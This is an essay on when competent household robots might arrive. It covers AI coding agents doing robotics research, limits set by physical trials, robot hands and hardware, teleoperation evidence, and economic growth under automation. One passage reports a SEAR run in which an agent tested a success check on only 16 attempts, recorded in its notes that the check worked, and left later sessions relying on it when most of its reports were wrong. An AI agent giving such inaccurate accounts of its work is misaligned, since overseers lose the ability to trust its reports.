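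The same two test results give different forecasts depending on whether failures are counted per chore or per step. If the failure rate for whole chores keeps falling by a third each year, robots will reach 99% success on this test in about ten years, around the start of 2037. If a typical chore has 20 steps and any failed step ruins it, success per step rose from about 90% to 96% in a year, so failures per step fell by more than half. If that rate of improvement continues, robots will reach 99% success on whole chores in about five and a half years, in 2032. The first date is after the ten-year period in which Goldberg ruled out humanoid butlers, and the second is less than two years after Levine's median estimate for the household robot.

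## Whether AI that does research speeds up robotics

Both dates are based on robotics research continuing at about its present speed. If AI systems take over much of that research, competent robots could arrive sooner. How much sooner depends on how much of the work an AI system can do without a robot.

A coding agent can read papers, write training code, train a policy on existing recordings, let it practise in simulation and look through videos of failed attempts. The agent still needs a robot to collect new robot data, to find out how real objects behave when a gripper touches them, and to check that a policy works outside the simulator.

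Language models have done some of the computer work for several years. One early job was writing reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's behaviour during reinforcement learning, for example by giving a simulated robot points for each step of hammering a nail. Xiao and colleagues describe how Eureka, a system from 2024, has a language model write a reward function, trains a policy on it, and then has the model revise the function using the training statistics. Eureka could repeat this many times because its simulator ran thousands of attempts a minute. A related system, DrEureka, also set how much to vary the simulated physics so that the policy would work on a real robot, but it finished all its revisions in simulation before using the real robot.

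Even in simulation, testing an idea can cost far more than writing it down. In Eurekaverse, a language model writes the simulated worlds where a policy trains. A full run costs about $15 in language-model fees but also occupies eight graphics processors for about 24 hours, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

### Programming a robot dog

For Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, spent a day in August 2025 trying to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. Anthropic randomly chose which four could use its AI model Claude.

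The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed some wrong claims online, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. But that team was faster at writing a program to steer the robot and at tracking its position. With only two teams, some of the difference could be due to who was in them.

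In the second phase of the project, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the computer tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which worked alone except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus took less than 10 minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. In 2025 the best Claude model had failed even to connect to the robot by itself.

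Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics, so this is good evidence that general AI progress can carry over to robots. But Opus still could not fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, without enough control to bring it back. A researcher with more robotics experience did program the robot to fetch it. Ilie and colleagues add that none of the tasks involved the harder, low-level parts of robot control. A robotics company already knows how to connect to its own robots, so it would save much less time than these volunteers did.

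### Whether better general models control robots better

ameliakmichael sees only a weak link between robotics and the most capable general models. Besides using small vision-language models that are already good enough for the job, robot companies mostly scale up their own models on their own data, so the release of a better general model doesn't seem to change much for them.

This is a fair description of policies that turn images directly into movements. But a general model can also control a robot by writing a program for it, and then the model's ability matters much more. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how well five general models did this in simulation. The models wrote Python programs that found objects in the camera image, calculated joint angles and closed the gripper. Each model had one or two hours to develop a program for each task, and a separate judge then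 tested the program from starting positions the model had not seen.

On four of the five sets of tasks, the models that scored higher on a general index of AI ability also did better with robots. Small differences on the index went with large differences in robot performance. Claude Opus 5 scored 48 on the index and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47, but on RoboLab, the hardest set, Opus's programs succeeded 62% of the time and GPT's 47%. With five models and three runs of each, the exact order could easily change. The programs failed mostly at the physical part of the job. In 78% of the failed attempts where the program recorded how far the gripper had closed, the gripper had closed without grasping anything.

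*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested newer models on 456 simulated tasks. The best, GPT-6 Astra, solved 34% under conditions like a real robot's, with only the robot's sensors and usually no chance to start again after a mistake. The researchers deliberately picked hard tasks, so Astra may do better on ordinary chores.

On 391 of the tasks, the models also got the exact state of the simulated world and unlimited fresh starts. Astra solved 77% of them, compared with 30% under realistic conditions. The fresh starts helped it more than the objects' exact positions did. Starting over is easy in simulation, but with a real robot someone or something has to put the objects back. The simulator also normally paused while a model was computing. When it kept running on 54 tasks that involved movement, the number Astra solved fell from 23 to 17. In a simulated football task, the only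 agents that won had trained a policy to play.

Models also get a lot of help from the people who write their tools. A model that can call a ready-made function for stacking objects in order has very little robotics left to do. In *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*, a Berkeley thesis that Goldberg supervised, Fu (2026) tested 12 models on seven tasks and found that they succeeded less often as their tools became more basic. Their programs also did worse than those of human experts. According to *CaP-X* (2026), a paper on the same work, an agent with more chances to see and correct its mistakes came close to human reliability on several tasks. These models were older than Astra.

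Fu concludes that a general-purpose robot probably needs both approaches, with programs for planning and recovering from failures, and learned policies for fast movements that involve contact. If he is right, better general models will help with planning and recovery sooner than with those movements. They may already be speeding up robotics a little, but nobody has compared robotics laboratories that use coding agents with similar ones that don't. The best evidence available on the field as a whole is ameliakmichael's observation that coding agents haven't dramatically sped it up.

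### Agents that run robot experiments

Writing a program for one task is only a small part of robotics research, which also includes finding better ways to train robots. The agents that Xiao and colleagues tested did some of that training research on real robots, after people helped them automate the resets and success checks.

All three agents first solved a simulated version of Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. Two of them then failed on the real version, in which friction and the block's motion varied from one attempt to the next. The agents did better when they could also train policies, and Xiao and colleagues report 99% success on several tasks. But the robot could retry up to eight times within one attempt. If the tries were independent, a robot that got each one right only 44% of the time would succeed within eight tries 99% of the time. The researchers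 defend the measure, arguing that a useful robot has to recover from mistakes.

In *SEAR*, an Opus agent did research on a smaller scale in simulation. It fine-tuned the robot policy π0.5 on successful attempts by programs it had written, tested the result and decided what to try next. On 40 household tasks, the fine-tuned policy succeeded 94% of the time, the same as the programs. On RoboLab, it succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 68% for the programs.

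SEAR attributes this to a shortage of demonstrations. RoboLab's simulator was slow, so the agent collected about a seventh as many per hour. The policy succeeded 21% of the time on tasks with fewer than 50 successful demonstrations and 94% on tasks with 300 or more. Task difficulty probably explains some of that gap, because the agent's programs produced few successes on the hardest tasks. Still, the automated researcher ran short of robot data even though all its robots were simulated.

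Agents also passed their mistakes on to later work. In one run, an agent wrote a program to check whether an object had reached the right place and tested it on only 16 attempts. The program then reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. The agent recorded in its notes that the check worked, and every later session relied on it. That run scored 4.6%, while two runs with the same set-up but without the faulty check scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

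Good notes can matter just as much. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47% on RoboLab with no saved programs or notes, 42% with its own, and 61% with Opus's. So one agent's work can save another agent time, as published research does for people, if someone checks it.

It is difficult to judge automatically whether a robot has succeeded at a task. Li and colleagues report that the best of thirteen AI systems for doing this reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. An agent that cannot tell a good grasp from a bad one may repeat its research loop many times without improving the robot. Li and colleagues also cite an October 2026 survey that found no independently verified case of recursive self-improvement in robotics.

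Real-world practice can mislead an agent even when the judge is reliable. In the SEAR experiments on real robots, agents practised each task until they had succeeded ten times in a row or 12 hours had passed. Six practice runs reached ten in a row, but only one then succeeded from all ten starting positions that a human operator set up. The agents had reset the objects themselves during practice and rarely put them in difficult positions. For Push-T, only 10 of Opus's 64 practice starts required a turn of more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10.

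### Simulators that AI builds

Researchers have begun to test ameliakmichael's suggestion that AI could build the simulators robots practise in. In *SimEX*, Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent make a rough simulation of a workspace from a photograph, a written description and a library of ready-made objects. The agent set itself tasks in the simulation and used them to improve its tools for seeing and moving objects.

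The agent then made a few attempts on the real robot. After each one, it replayed the same program in the simulator and corrected the simulator if the simulated robot behaved differently. It also generated several possible repairs to its tools, tested them in simulation and tried the most promising one on the real robot.

With ten minutes of robot time per task, the robot succeeded in 26 of 30 trials across towel folding, barcode scanning and handling plates. The strongest alternative method succeeded in three. The towel simulation was crude, which suggests that a simulator can be useful if it gets the general behaviour right. This is a small experiment by one team, but it is the best evidence that AI can reduce the number of real trials.

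An uncorrected simulator can still be badly misleading. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), coding agents designed simple robots to cross obstacles, and people built the designs that passed in simulation. None of the first 15 crossed the real course. When an agent saw a video of its robot failing, it redesigned the robot and sometimes corrected the simulator too. These changes removed 72% of the failures at the two easier levels.

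Training on a real robot is sometimes easier than simulating it. In *SEAR*, an agent taught a robot hand with 22 joints to type on a number pad at over five keys a second. The training took two and a half hours on the real hand, which later proved hard to simulate accurately.

*Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) uses coding agents to build simulators, mainly because the simulators should improve as the agents do. The simulators still often contain errors, so four other agents check each one, including one that tries to break it. *Video2World* (2026) gives agents the harder task of building a working simulator, including its physics, from a video of a robot.

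Fu describes a way to make robot data without simulating forces. Software builds a 3D model of an object from a phone scan and copies the object's motion from one video of a person doing the task. It then generates images of a robot moving the object the same way from many starting positions. One graphics chip produces a demonstration every 1.3 seconds, about 27 times faster than a person operating a robot.

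A policy trained on 150 real demonstrations of putting a mug on a coffee maker succeeded 73% of the time. Policies trained on generated demonstrations succeeded 33% of the time with 150 demonstrations and 80% with 1,000. At the stated speeds, producing the 1,000 generated demonstrations would take about half an hour, including ten minutes of preparation, while collecting the 150 real ones would take about an hour and a half. Generating demonstrations this way doesn't work for cloth or for pushing objects, where forces matter most.

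### How much physical trials limit the speed-up

AI research can speed up more easily than robotics research because agents can test most of their ideas on a computer. In November 2025 Anthropic said its models could not yet do AI research truly autonomously. The company has since had Claude train other models, without human help, to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour. According to Anthropic, the models scored better on public tests of all ten after Claude trained them, and they were no less capable. These tests gave Claude a clear score to improve, which much robotics research lacks.

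Physical trials limit how much AI can speed up robotics research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 40 spent on physical trials and 60 on computer work. If AI does the computer work ten times faster, that work takes 6 days and the whole project takes 46, which is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the computer work took no time, the trials would still take 40 days, so the project could be at most 2.5 times as fast.

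In general, if p is the share of time spent on physical trials and AI speeds up the rest by a factor of s,

speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/s)

| Share of time on physical trials | Other work 3 times faster | Other work 10 times faster | Other work takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 40% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Opus did the robot-dog tasks about 19 times faster than the people who had Claude's help. If AI sped up all the computer work in robotics by that much, a project that spends 40% of its time on physical trials would go only 2.3 times as fast. Making the AI faster still would speed up the project very little, because the physical trials would take just as long.

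Nobody knows p for robotics as a whole. It is close to zero for connecting a laptop to a robot and much higher for finding out whether a robot can run a house. Xiao and colleagues propose measuring something similar, the share of research time during which a robot is running an experiment. None of their agents kept a robot busy all the time, because they also had to read results, write code and wait for the language model. But these were single projects that lasted a few hours, and a company developing a household robot might spend its time very differently.

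The formula also assumes that trials and computer work happen one after the other, but a company can write code while its robots are running, or buy more robots. When Xiao and colleagues went from one robot and one agent to eight of each, the time needed for Push-T fell from about five hours to two. The work was only about 2.5 times as fast, partly because the agents spent more time reading each other's results.

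Better AI could also reduce the amount of physical testing. If it cuts the time spent on trials by a factor of k, the formula becomes

speed-up = 1 / (p/k + (1 − p)/s)

With p = 0.4, s = 10 and k = 4, the 100-day project takes 10 days of trials and 6 days of computer work, which makes it about 6 times as fast as before instead of 2.2 times. If competent robots would otherwise need 15 more years of research, this speed-up would cut the wait to about two and a half years. Good enough coding agents could provide it without ever improving themselves. To reach the thirtyfold speed-up behind the robot boom in AI 2027, k would have to be at least 12, even if the computer work took no time.

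The results of Hu and colleagues suggest that k can be well above 1 for simple tasks. We can't work out how large it is from their comparison of methods after ten minutes of robot time, because we don't know how long the weaker ones would have needed to catch up. Inference Magazine expects very good AI to reduce rounds of physical testing but not eliminate them, particularly for new hardware.

Reducing the number of trials is harder when the aim is to confirm that a robot is reliable. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, a company needs about 300 successes in a row. For a failure rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. A more intelligent researcher needs just as many, unless a simulator is accurate enough to replace some of the real trials.

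With enough robots, a company can run these tests quickly. If a chore takes ten minutes, 100 robots can do it 3,000 times in five hours. But Levine's household robot has to keep working for six months or a year, and some problems, such as worn parts or a change in the family's routine, may appear only after months in the same home.

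## Whether robot bodies or robot software are the limit

Worn parts are a hardware problem that more training data can't fix. If current robot bodies are good enough, better learning alone could produce competent robots, whether the improvement comes from a data flywheel or from automated researchers. If they aren't, neither approach can succeed without new hardware. Self-improving AI might help people invent that hardware, but someone would still have to build and test it.

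Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but they aren't very useful. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about why. Cotra, of the AI-evaluation group METR, asks whether humanoids have "bad bodies" or "bad brains", and leans towards brains. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, thinks the bodies are a serious problem too.

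Cotra believes that software was also the main obstacle for self-driving cars. Language models learned to code, hold conversations and write essays at around the same time because they trained on a very broad range of text. She expects training on a broad range of physical tasks to have a similar effect, and the resulting software could take control of existing robots. She acknowledges that clumsy hands or poor touch might be the main limit.

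Lee points to the human hand, which has many touch sensors and moves very precisely. Robots can dance, he says, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. He also thinks robots are worse than people on energy use, reliability and repair costs. The two were discussing when AI could sustain itself without any human labour, which would take far more than a household robot, since a body good enough for a kitchen could still be useless in a mine.

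### The teleoperation test

Having a person operate a robot remotely is one way to test whether its body or its software is the limit. If the person can do a task that the robot's own software can't, the body is good enough for that task and the software is the limit.

The commenter on Inference Magazine's essay argues that an AI produced by an intelligence explosion could pilot existing robots without first doing years of robotics research. People get fairly good at operating an unfamiliar robot after only hours of practice, the commenter reasons, and an AI that wasn't substantially better at this than people would hardly deserve to be called the product of an intelligence explosion. The commenter, who admits to not being an expert on the hardware, remembers a video from perhaps ten or more years ago in which a teleoperated robot folded sheets and cleared a table in a messy house.

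Sceptics reply that if the bodies were good enough, companies could already put people in charge of them. Plenty of people around the world would operate a robot for a dollar an hour, yet teleoperated workers are rare. (Remote staff do help the robots at Weave and Ultra, but only when the software gets stuck.)

This shows that teleoperation is seldom profitable, but not why. Suppose a remote operator takes six times as long as someone working on the spot. At a dollar an hour, the operator costs six dollars for work the person on the spot would finish in an hour, not counting the robot. An AI pilot would need no wage and might work faster. But if the robot's body causes the delay, the AI will be just as slow.

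### What people can do through a robot

*Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful measurements. It compares bare hands with four ways of controlling a pair of robot arms on ten tasks, including folding a towel, taking the cap off a pen, pouring water, removing the lids from bowls and scooping up rice with a spoon. The robot had two-fingered grippers for four of the tasks and a five-fingered hand for the other six. Each task had 40 trials per method.

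| Method | Successes in 400 trials | Time for the ten tasks (bare hands = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | 397 | 1 |
| Virtual-reality controls | 309 | 10.7 |
| Replica arms that the operator moves | 328 | 8.0 |
| Replica arms with force feedback | 360 | 7.2 |
| Replica arms with force feedback and learned guidance | 394 | 6.2 |

Each time is the sum of the average times for the tasks, counting only successful attempts. The learned guidance makes the replica arms harder to move in directions that have tended to end in failure. With it, people succeeded almost as often using the robot as using their own hands. So the robot's body was good enough for all ten tasks, though it may have been too slow for some jobs.

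The tasks were short, and Zhou and colleagues were testing their own system. An earlier version did less well on a longer job. *UniBiDex* (2026) reports that people tidying a kitchen through a robot completed all five parts in 75% of trials with replica arms and 60% with virtual-reality controls. If every part was equally hard, a 75% success rate for the whole job means about 94% for each part, so small failure rates add up for human operators too.

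The test also requires measuring how well software controls the same body. In Physical Intelligence's version of the Robot Olympics, people could do the tasks by operating the robots, but the trained policies succeeded only about half the time, so software was the main limit on those tasks. The body was the limit on the gold-medal tasks that the grippers physically couldn't do.

On simple tasks, trained policies may control a robot as well as people do. In *Teleopit* (2026), people operating a humanoid put a bottle in a box in 96 of 100 trials, and two policies trained on recordings of those trials did it in 18 and 19 of 20.

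### Why failure proves less than success

When a person operating a robot fails at a task, the controls may be the cause. The operator usually sees the scene through cameras or from a distance, often can't feel what the robot is touching, and has to steer robot hands that don't move like their own.

Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, chose three tasks that skilled operators consistently failed. The robot had to carry a plate of eight small tomatoes without spilling them, stand a marker pen on its end after passing it from one gripper to the other, and pour from a bottle into a glass. In ten attempts at each task, operators succeeded once at the pen task and never at the other two.

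The researchers then had a coding agent write software that filtered the operator's commands. While the robot carried the plate, for instance, the filter kept the two grippers level with each other. The agent studied recordings of the attempts and revised its filters twice. Operators then succeeded at 70% of attempts with the plate and 90% with each of the others. The robot hadn't changed, so its body must have been capable of these tasks from the beginning.

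How people control the robot can make an even larger difference to how much gets done. In *DexDirect* (2026), ten people used each of three control methods for the same amount of time. They collected 481 successful demonstrations by guiding the robot's arm directly, compared with 151 and 28 using the other two methods.

Some of the slowness also comes from lack of practice. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) compares people moving an eye-surgery instrument by remote control and by hand. On their fourth attempt, they took about 111 seconds by remote control and 37 seconds by hand, but the gap had been shrinking by about 27 seconds per attempt. They took longer by remote control because they moved slowly and in short bursts, not because they took a longer route.

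A learned policy can even outperform a human operator. In *SLIM* (2025), a policy controlled a walking robot with an arm faster and more accurately than human operators, who misjudged distances through a single camera and had trouble coordinating the arm with the legs. So teleoperation shows the minimum a robot body can do, and good software might do considerably more. This supports the commenter on Inference Magazine's essay, who expects AI to be a substantially better pilot than a person.

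But some failures are due to the body. Liconti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed this in *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands* by locking some of the joints in a robot hand. The same person, using the same motion-tracking gloves, operated four versions of the hand, ranging from two fingers with 5 movable joints to five fingers with 16. Each version attempted 18 tasks, with 20 recorded trials per task. Task completion counted for 80% of the score, and speed compared with people counted for 20%.

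Extra joints were essential for some tasks but barely helped with others. The hand could use chopsticks only when its thumb or fingers could move sideways, but the two-fingered version used scissors about as well as the full hand. A third finger made grasping much steadier, while a fourth and fifth added little if they couldn't move sideways. Even the full hand couldn't reliably keep rotating an object between its fingers while holding it up, which people did easily.

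Liconti and colleagues warn that their scores combine the hand, the controls and the operator's skill, so the failure at turning objects is inconclusive, like the spilled tomatoes. The comparison between the four versions is more convincing because only the joints changed. It suggests that present bodies can do a lot of ordinary housework, where a firm grip is often enough, but that simple grippers will still limit work with small parts and with tools that have to move within the hand.

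### Strength, touch and price

Robot hands have historically been weaker and less sensitive to touch than human hands. Inference Magazine quotes Construction Physics, which estimates that an average man can lift 20 kg or more in each hand. The hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 could carry 9 kg, and the Shadow Dexterous Hand could carry 4 kg. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors and can distinguish textures that differ by nanometres. One robot hand had 17 touch sensors, and another, from Unitree, had 94.

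These figures are for older hands, so the best hands of 2026 may be stronger and more sensitive. Newer hands have plenty of joints. The hand Song and colleagues used to hold the wine glass has 15, and the one trained to type in *SEAR* has 22. But Liconti and colleagues caution that a joint count measures only a hand's potential.

It is also unclear how much strength and sense of touch a useful robot needs. The arms that Zhou and colleagues used can carry at most 3.5 kg each, which is plenty for cups, towels and bowls but not enough to lift a full suitcase or a frail person out of bed.

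Touch helps, but its importance varies by task. In *Dexterous Manipulation with a Bi-Manual Anthropomorphic Teleoperation Robot*, letting operators feel pressure on their fingertips raised their score on a block-moving test by 26% and made them about 1.3 times faster at setting a table. The filters that kept the tomatoes on the plate, however, used only the robot's joint positions and no touch sensors. Song and colleagues say touch could help their system notice when an object is slipping, which is closer to what Brooks means when he says dexterity depends on touch.

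Better hands don't have to resemble human ones. *YUBI* (2026) compares two handheld grippers of the kind people use to record training data. On five tasks, the new design was 1.4 to 4.2 times as fast as the older one and came much closer to the speed of bare hands. People used their own arms and eyes with both grippers, so the difference came from the gripper, not from remote controls or software.

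In Agility Robotics' *Physical AI Is Enabled By Mechanical Hardware* (2026), Jonathan Hurst compares today's five-fingered robot hands to the flapping wings on early flying machines. He expects engineers to stop copying the human body exactly once they understand the physics better. But he argues that hardware won't become a commodity, because friction, weight and springiness determine how a robot responds when it touches something, and software can act only through them. Hurst owns part of Agility, so he has a financial interest in good hardware being important.

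Cotra asks whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem is price, and prices usually fall as production grows. Otherwise, building one still requires an invention. She would like to see a graph of how fast robot hands are improving, which would be better evidence than her intuition or Lee's.

### Batteries, wear and repair

A robot with excellent hands is still a poor worker if it spends most of its time charging or waiting for a technician. Lee imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two and needs repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Lee's figures are illustrative rather than measured, but a demonstration video doesn't show a robot's price, how long it can run or how often it needs repairs.

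Short battery life is the easier problem to work around. A robot that runs for two hours and then charges for one can still work 16 hours a day. If the owner swaps batteries, it hardly has to stop. Robots that stay in one place, like Dyna's towel-folding arms, can plug into the wall.

Frequent repairs do more damage. Leaving out electricity and supervision, the cost of an hour's work is roughly

P/L + R/M

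where P is the price of the robot, L is the number of hours it lasts, R is the cost of a repair and M is the number of hours between repairs. Suppose a $20,000 robot lasts for 10,000 hours and needs a $500 repair every 100 hours. The purchase costs $2 an hour and the repairs cost $5. Halving the price of the robot would save $1 an hour, but making it run twice as long between repairs would save $2.50. Cheap humanoids could therefore still be expensive workers.

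These repairs may be unavoidable in hands. Motors strong enough for a good grip don't fit inside fingers, so Hurst expects designers to put them in the forearm and connect them to the fingers with tendons, as in the human arm. He says tendons aren't durable and owners will have to replace them, as they will the soles of the robot's feet. That could be acceptable if the part is cheap and takes minutes to change. It would be much worse if the robot had to go back to the factory, as in Lee's example of an elbow motor that wears out within a week.

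Lee's main evidence that such problems matter is Starship, whose wheeled robots deliver food. He saw them six years before the interview and expected them to be everywhere soon, since they already worked well. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still far from everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human help and thin profits held them back, though he says he can't tell the exact reasons. Starship is therefore better evidence that working robots can spread slowly than that their bodies are the cause.

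He also thinks low cost and durability could make up for clumsy hands. Companies with many cheap, reliable humanoids could still automate most tasks, perhaps by fitting machines with bigger knobs. Factories have long changed the surroundings to suit the robot, but this would work less well in homes, where owners may not want to replace every handle and jar.

### Inventing better bodies

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to invent better robot hands through a £57 million programme that funds 26 teams, according to its *Robot Dexterity*. Jenny Read, who wrote the programme's thesis, takes a stronger position on hands than Lee. She argues that general-purpose automation of manual labour won't be possible until someone creates dexterous robot hands and arms at a reasonable cost (Read, 2024). *Robot Actuators* (Gudipat and Read, 2025) adds that robot bodies haven't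 advanced as fast as computing.

Much of the work is on actuators, the parts that make a robot move. Most robots use electric motors, which must be heavy to be strong and work badly when very small. Inference Magazine explains that a tiny motor mostly produces heat. Motors also typically need gearboxes, which add friction and bulk.

Several ARIA teams are therefore developing artificial muscles. One team places liquid droplets between layers of electrodes, so that an electric current squeezes the droplets and the material contracts. Another is working on a rubbery material that contracts like muscle but so far needs a very high voltage. Other teams hope to use fewer gearboxes, for example by replacing the gears with magnets or by using clutches to send power from one gearbox to several joints.

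Other projects aim to give robots a sense of touch. One team has made a material whose electrical conductivity changes with the force on it, and plans to combine it with strain and temperature sensors in an artificial skin. Another detects force from changes in voltage across a continuous sheet, and a third uses changes in magnetic fields.

Hurst would probably back different projects from ARIA's. He thinks polymer artificial muscles are still far away and expects improved electric motors to remain the main actuators. If he is right, steady engineering may produce adequate bodies without a breakthrough in materials. ARIA's projects matter more if motors turn out to be too heavy or too weak for good hands.

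AI could help with either approach. It could suggest new materials, model how they behave and work out where to put sensors so that the wiring fits. But the models need data from real experiments, and Inference Magazine doubts that a simulation could fully replace testing a material through a month of intense use. As with trials of robot policies, this physical testing limits how much AI can speed up the whole project.

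Engineers can shorten some wear tests. A robot that closes its hand once every five seconds, day and night, does so about 6.3 million times a year. A test machine that closes the hand ten times a second reaches that number in just over a week. But rapid movement may heat the material and make it fail in a different way, and some damage, such as slow drying or cracking with age, depends on time as well as movement. A team can test a hundred designs at once, but it still has to wait for the results before improving on them.

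Suppose a new robot finger needs ten rounds of redesign, and each includes a month-long wear test. The tests take ten months even if AI produces every new design instantly. If AI cuts the rounds to three, the tests take three months. These delays are long compared with the timescale of an intelligence explosion, but wear tests alone can't hold robots back for decades. A delay that long would require a harder obstacle, such as a muscle material that nobody knows how to make.

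## What each answer implies for long-run automation

If AI research turned out to be much harder to automate than researchers had thought, people who believe competent robots depend on recursive self-improvement would have to push back their robot forecasts a long way. People who expect data flywheels and engineering to be enough could leave theirs almost unchanged.

A formula makes this more precise. Pick a date, and let q be the chance that strong recursive self-improvement arrives early enough to affect robots by then. Let a be the chance of competent robots by that date if it does, and b the chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of competent robots is

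P = q·a + (1 − q)·b

The table works this out for two people who agree that a is 0.9 but disagree about b. The numbers are only an illustration.

| View | P if q = 0.5 | P if q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots depend heavily on recursive self-improvement (b = 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Robots can probably manage without it (b = 0.7) | 0.8 | 0.75 |

Halving q lowers one forecast by 20 percentage points and the other by only 5. In general, P changes by (a − b) times the change in q, so a − b measures how much robots depend on recursive self-improvement.

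That difference is small for next year, when competent robots are unlikely either way, and for 2100, when most roboticists would expect them either way. The disagreement matters most for the years in between.

If AI research stalled because AI progress in general had slowed, robot policies would suffer too, since they rely so much on language models. Halving q alone gives P = 0.75, but also cutting b from 0.7 to 0.5 would lower P to 0.6.

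### Robots first, cognitive work first, or both together

If automated AI research stalls but robots keep improving, physical automation begins with people in charge. Human engineers design the robots, and ordinary companies decide how many to build. Warehouses, laundries and eventually homes get more robots, but there is no sudden increase in the number of automated scientists. An intelligence explosion could still come later, since capable robots could help build chip factories.

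In a 2025 podcast, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI described the opposite order, in which AI can do all cognitive work before robots become widespread. Sevilla guessed that AI would be able to do all cognitive work as cheaply as people by 2034. Edelman said 2035, with a 90% range from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. They thought companies would then need about three years to build robots in large numbers, so there might be hundreds of millions of robots by 2038.

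Sevilla expected this delay mainly because robots take time to manufacture. He thought the software for physical work would be ready. If Goldberg and Brooks are right about how long robots take to learn dexterous work, the delay could be much longer than three years.

In the meantime, AI could direct human workers. Lee told Cotra that AI might be able to run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra thought a few thousand people might be enough if they worked alongside millions of robots. Lee thought it would take tens of millions of people, because mines, forests and telephone poles are spread all over the world and each needs somebody nearby.

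Cognitive and physical automation could also arrive together. Cotra expects this, since companies are already trying to automate both. She thinks it is more likely than not that within ten years AI will be able to maintain itself and keep growing without any human labour. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

### How physical work can limit growth

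Economists call a task a bottleneck if output can't grow without more of it. If AI automates everything else, the bottleneck tasks limit how much the economy can produce. For example, a restaurant with perfect accounts, a brilliant menu and one cook can't serve more dinners until it finds another cook.

Sevilla put the share of US working time that people spend on tasks they could do entirely remotely at about 30%. Without robots, AI could take over only those tasks. Let C be the amount of cognitive work the economy does and M the amount of physical work, with both equal to 1 today. If neither can easily replace the other, a simple formula for total output is

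Y = 1 / (0.3/C + 0.7/M)

If AI increases cognitive work tenfold while physical work stays the same, output rises by only 37%. Even unlimited cognitive work would raise it by 43%. The fixed time needed for physical trials similarly limited how much AI could speed up a robotics project.

The result is very different if cognitive work can replace physical work more easily, for example through better designs that need less assembly. Economists often use this formula instead:

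Y = C^0.3 × M^0.7

Now ten times as much cognitive work doubles output, a thousand times as much multiplies it by eight, and there is no upper limit. The technical name for this ease of replacement is the elasticity of substitution. It is 0.5 in the formula with a limit and 1 in the formula without one. (Working time is also only a rough guide to the weights, since economists would normally use shares of income.)

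Sevilla estimates that the economy could grow by 10% a year for a few years without robots, and by 30% or more if AI automated every job. The 10% looks high by his own rule of thumb that automating 1% of tasks in a year adds about one percentage point to growth. Automating the 30% of tasks that can be done remotely over a decade would add three points a year to normal growth of about 2%. To reach 10%, AI would have to take over those tasks in less than four years or greatly speed up science.

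Edelman argued that physical work might hold the economy back much less than this. Unskilled people could do skilled manual jobs if a phone or headset showed them exactly what to do, so the amount of useful physical work could grow without robots. She also thought that a thousand times as many researchers could make ten years of progress in one year in some fields, although the average might be nearer three. Sevilla replied that the extra workers would still have the same number of machines. He doubted that moving people into robot factories would increase robot production by much more than 50%.

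The bottleneck also creates a strong incentive to remove it. In the formula with a limit, once cognitive work is abundant, doubling physical work doubles output. Companies would pay enormous sums for robots that could do physical work.

Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a manual job and hire a person for the rest. If people did only 1% of each job and machines were plentiful, the same workforce could in principle produce 100 times as much. The last 1% would therefore eventually stop an industrial explosion, but only after enormous growth. In practice the limit could come sooner, because a worker stationed at a mine in Chile can't also help a robot on a telephone pole in Ohio.

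Published growth forecasts vary just as widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) contrasts Aschenbrenner's suggestion of growth of 30% a year or more by the end of the decade with a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could add a total of 7% to world output over ten years. Growth of 30% a year for ten years would make the economy nearly 14 times as large. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a smaller gain than Goldman Sachs does. But according to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), he deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead, so his estimate is of little use for predicting an economy with competent robots in the 2040s.

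### From directed workers to robot factories

Forethought describes an industrial explosion in three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots run factories without them, and finally very small machines do the building. The explosion begins with human workers because directing them needs only cognitive AI. Cameras and microphones would let AI watch manual workers, advise them as they work, redesign whole production lines and coordinate large projects.

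Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI could increase physical output about tenfold. They assume that AI makes individual workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers doubles as people lose office jobs. Multiplying these factors gives 12, which they round down.

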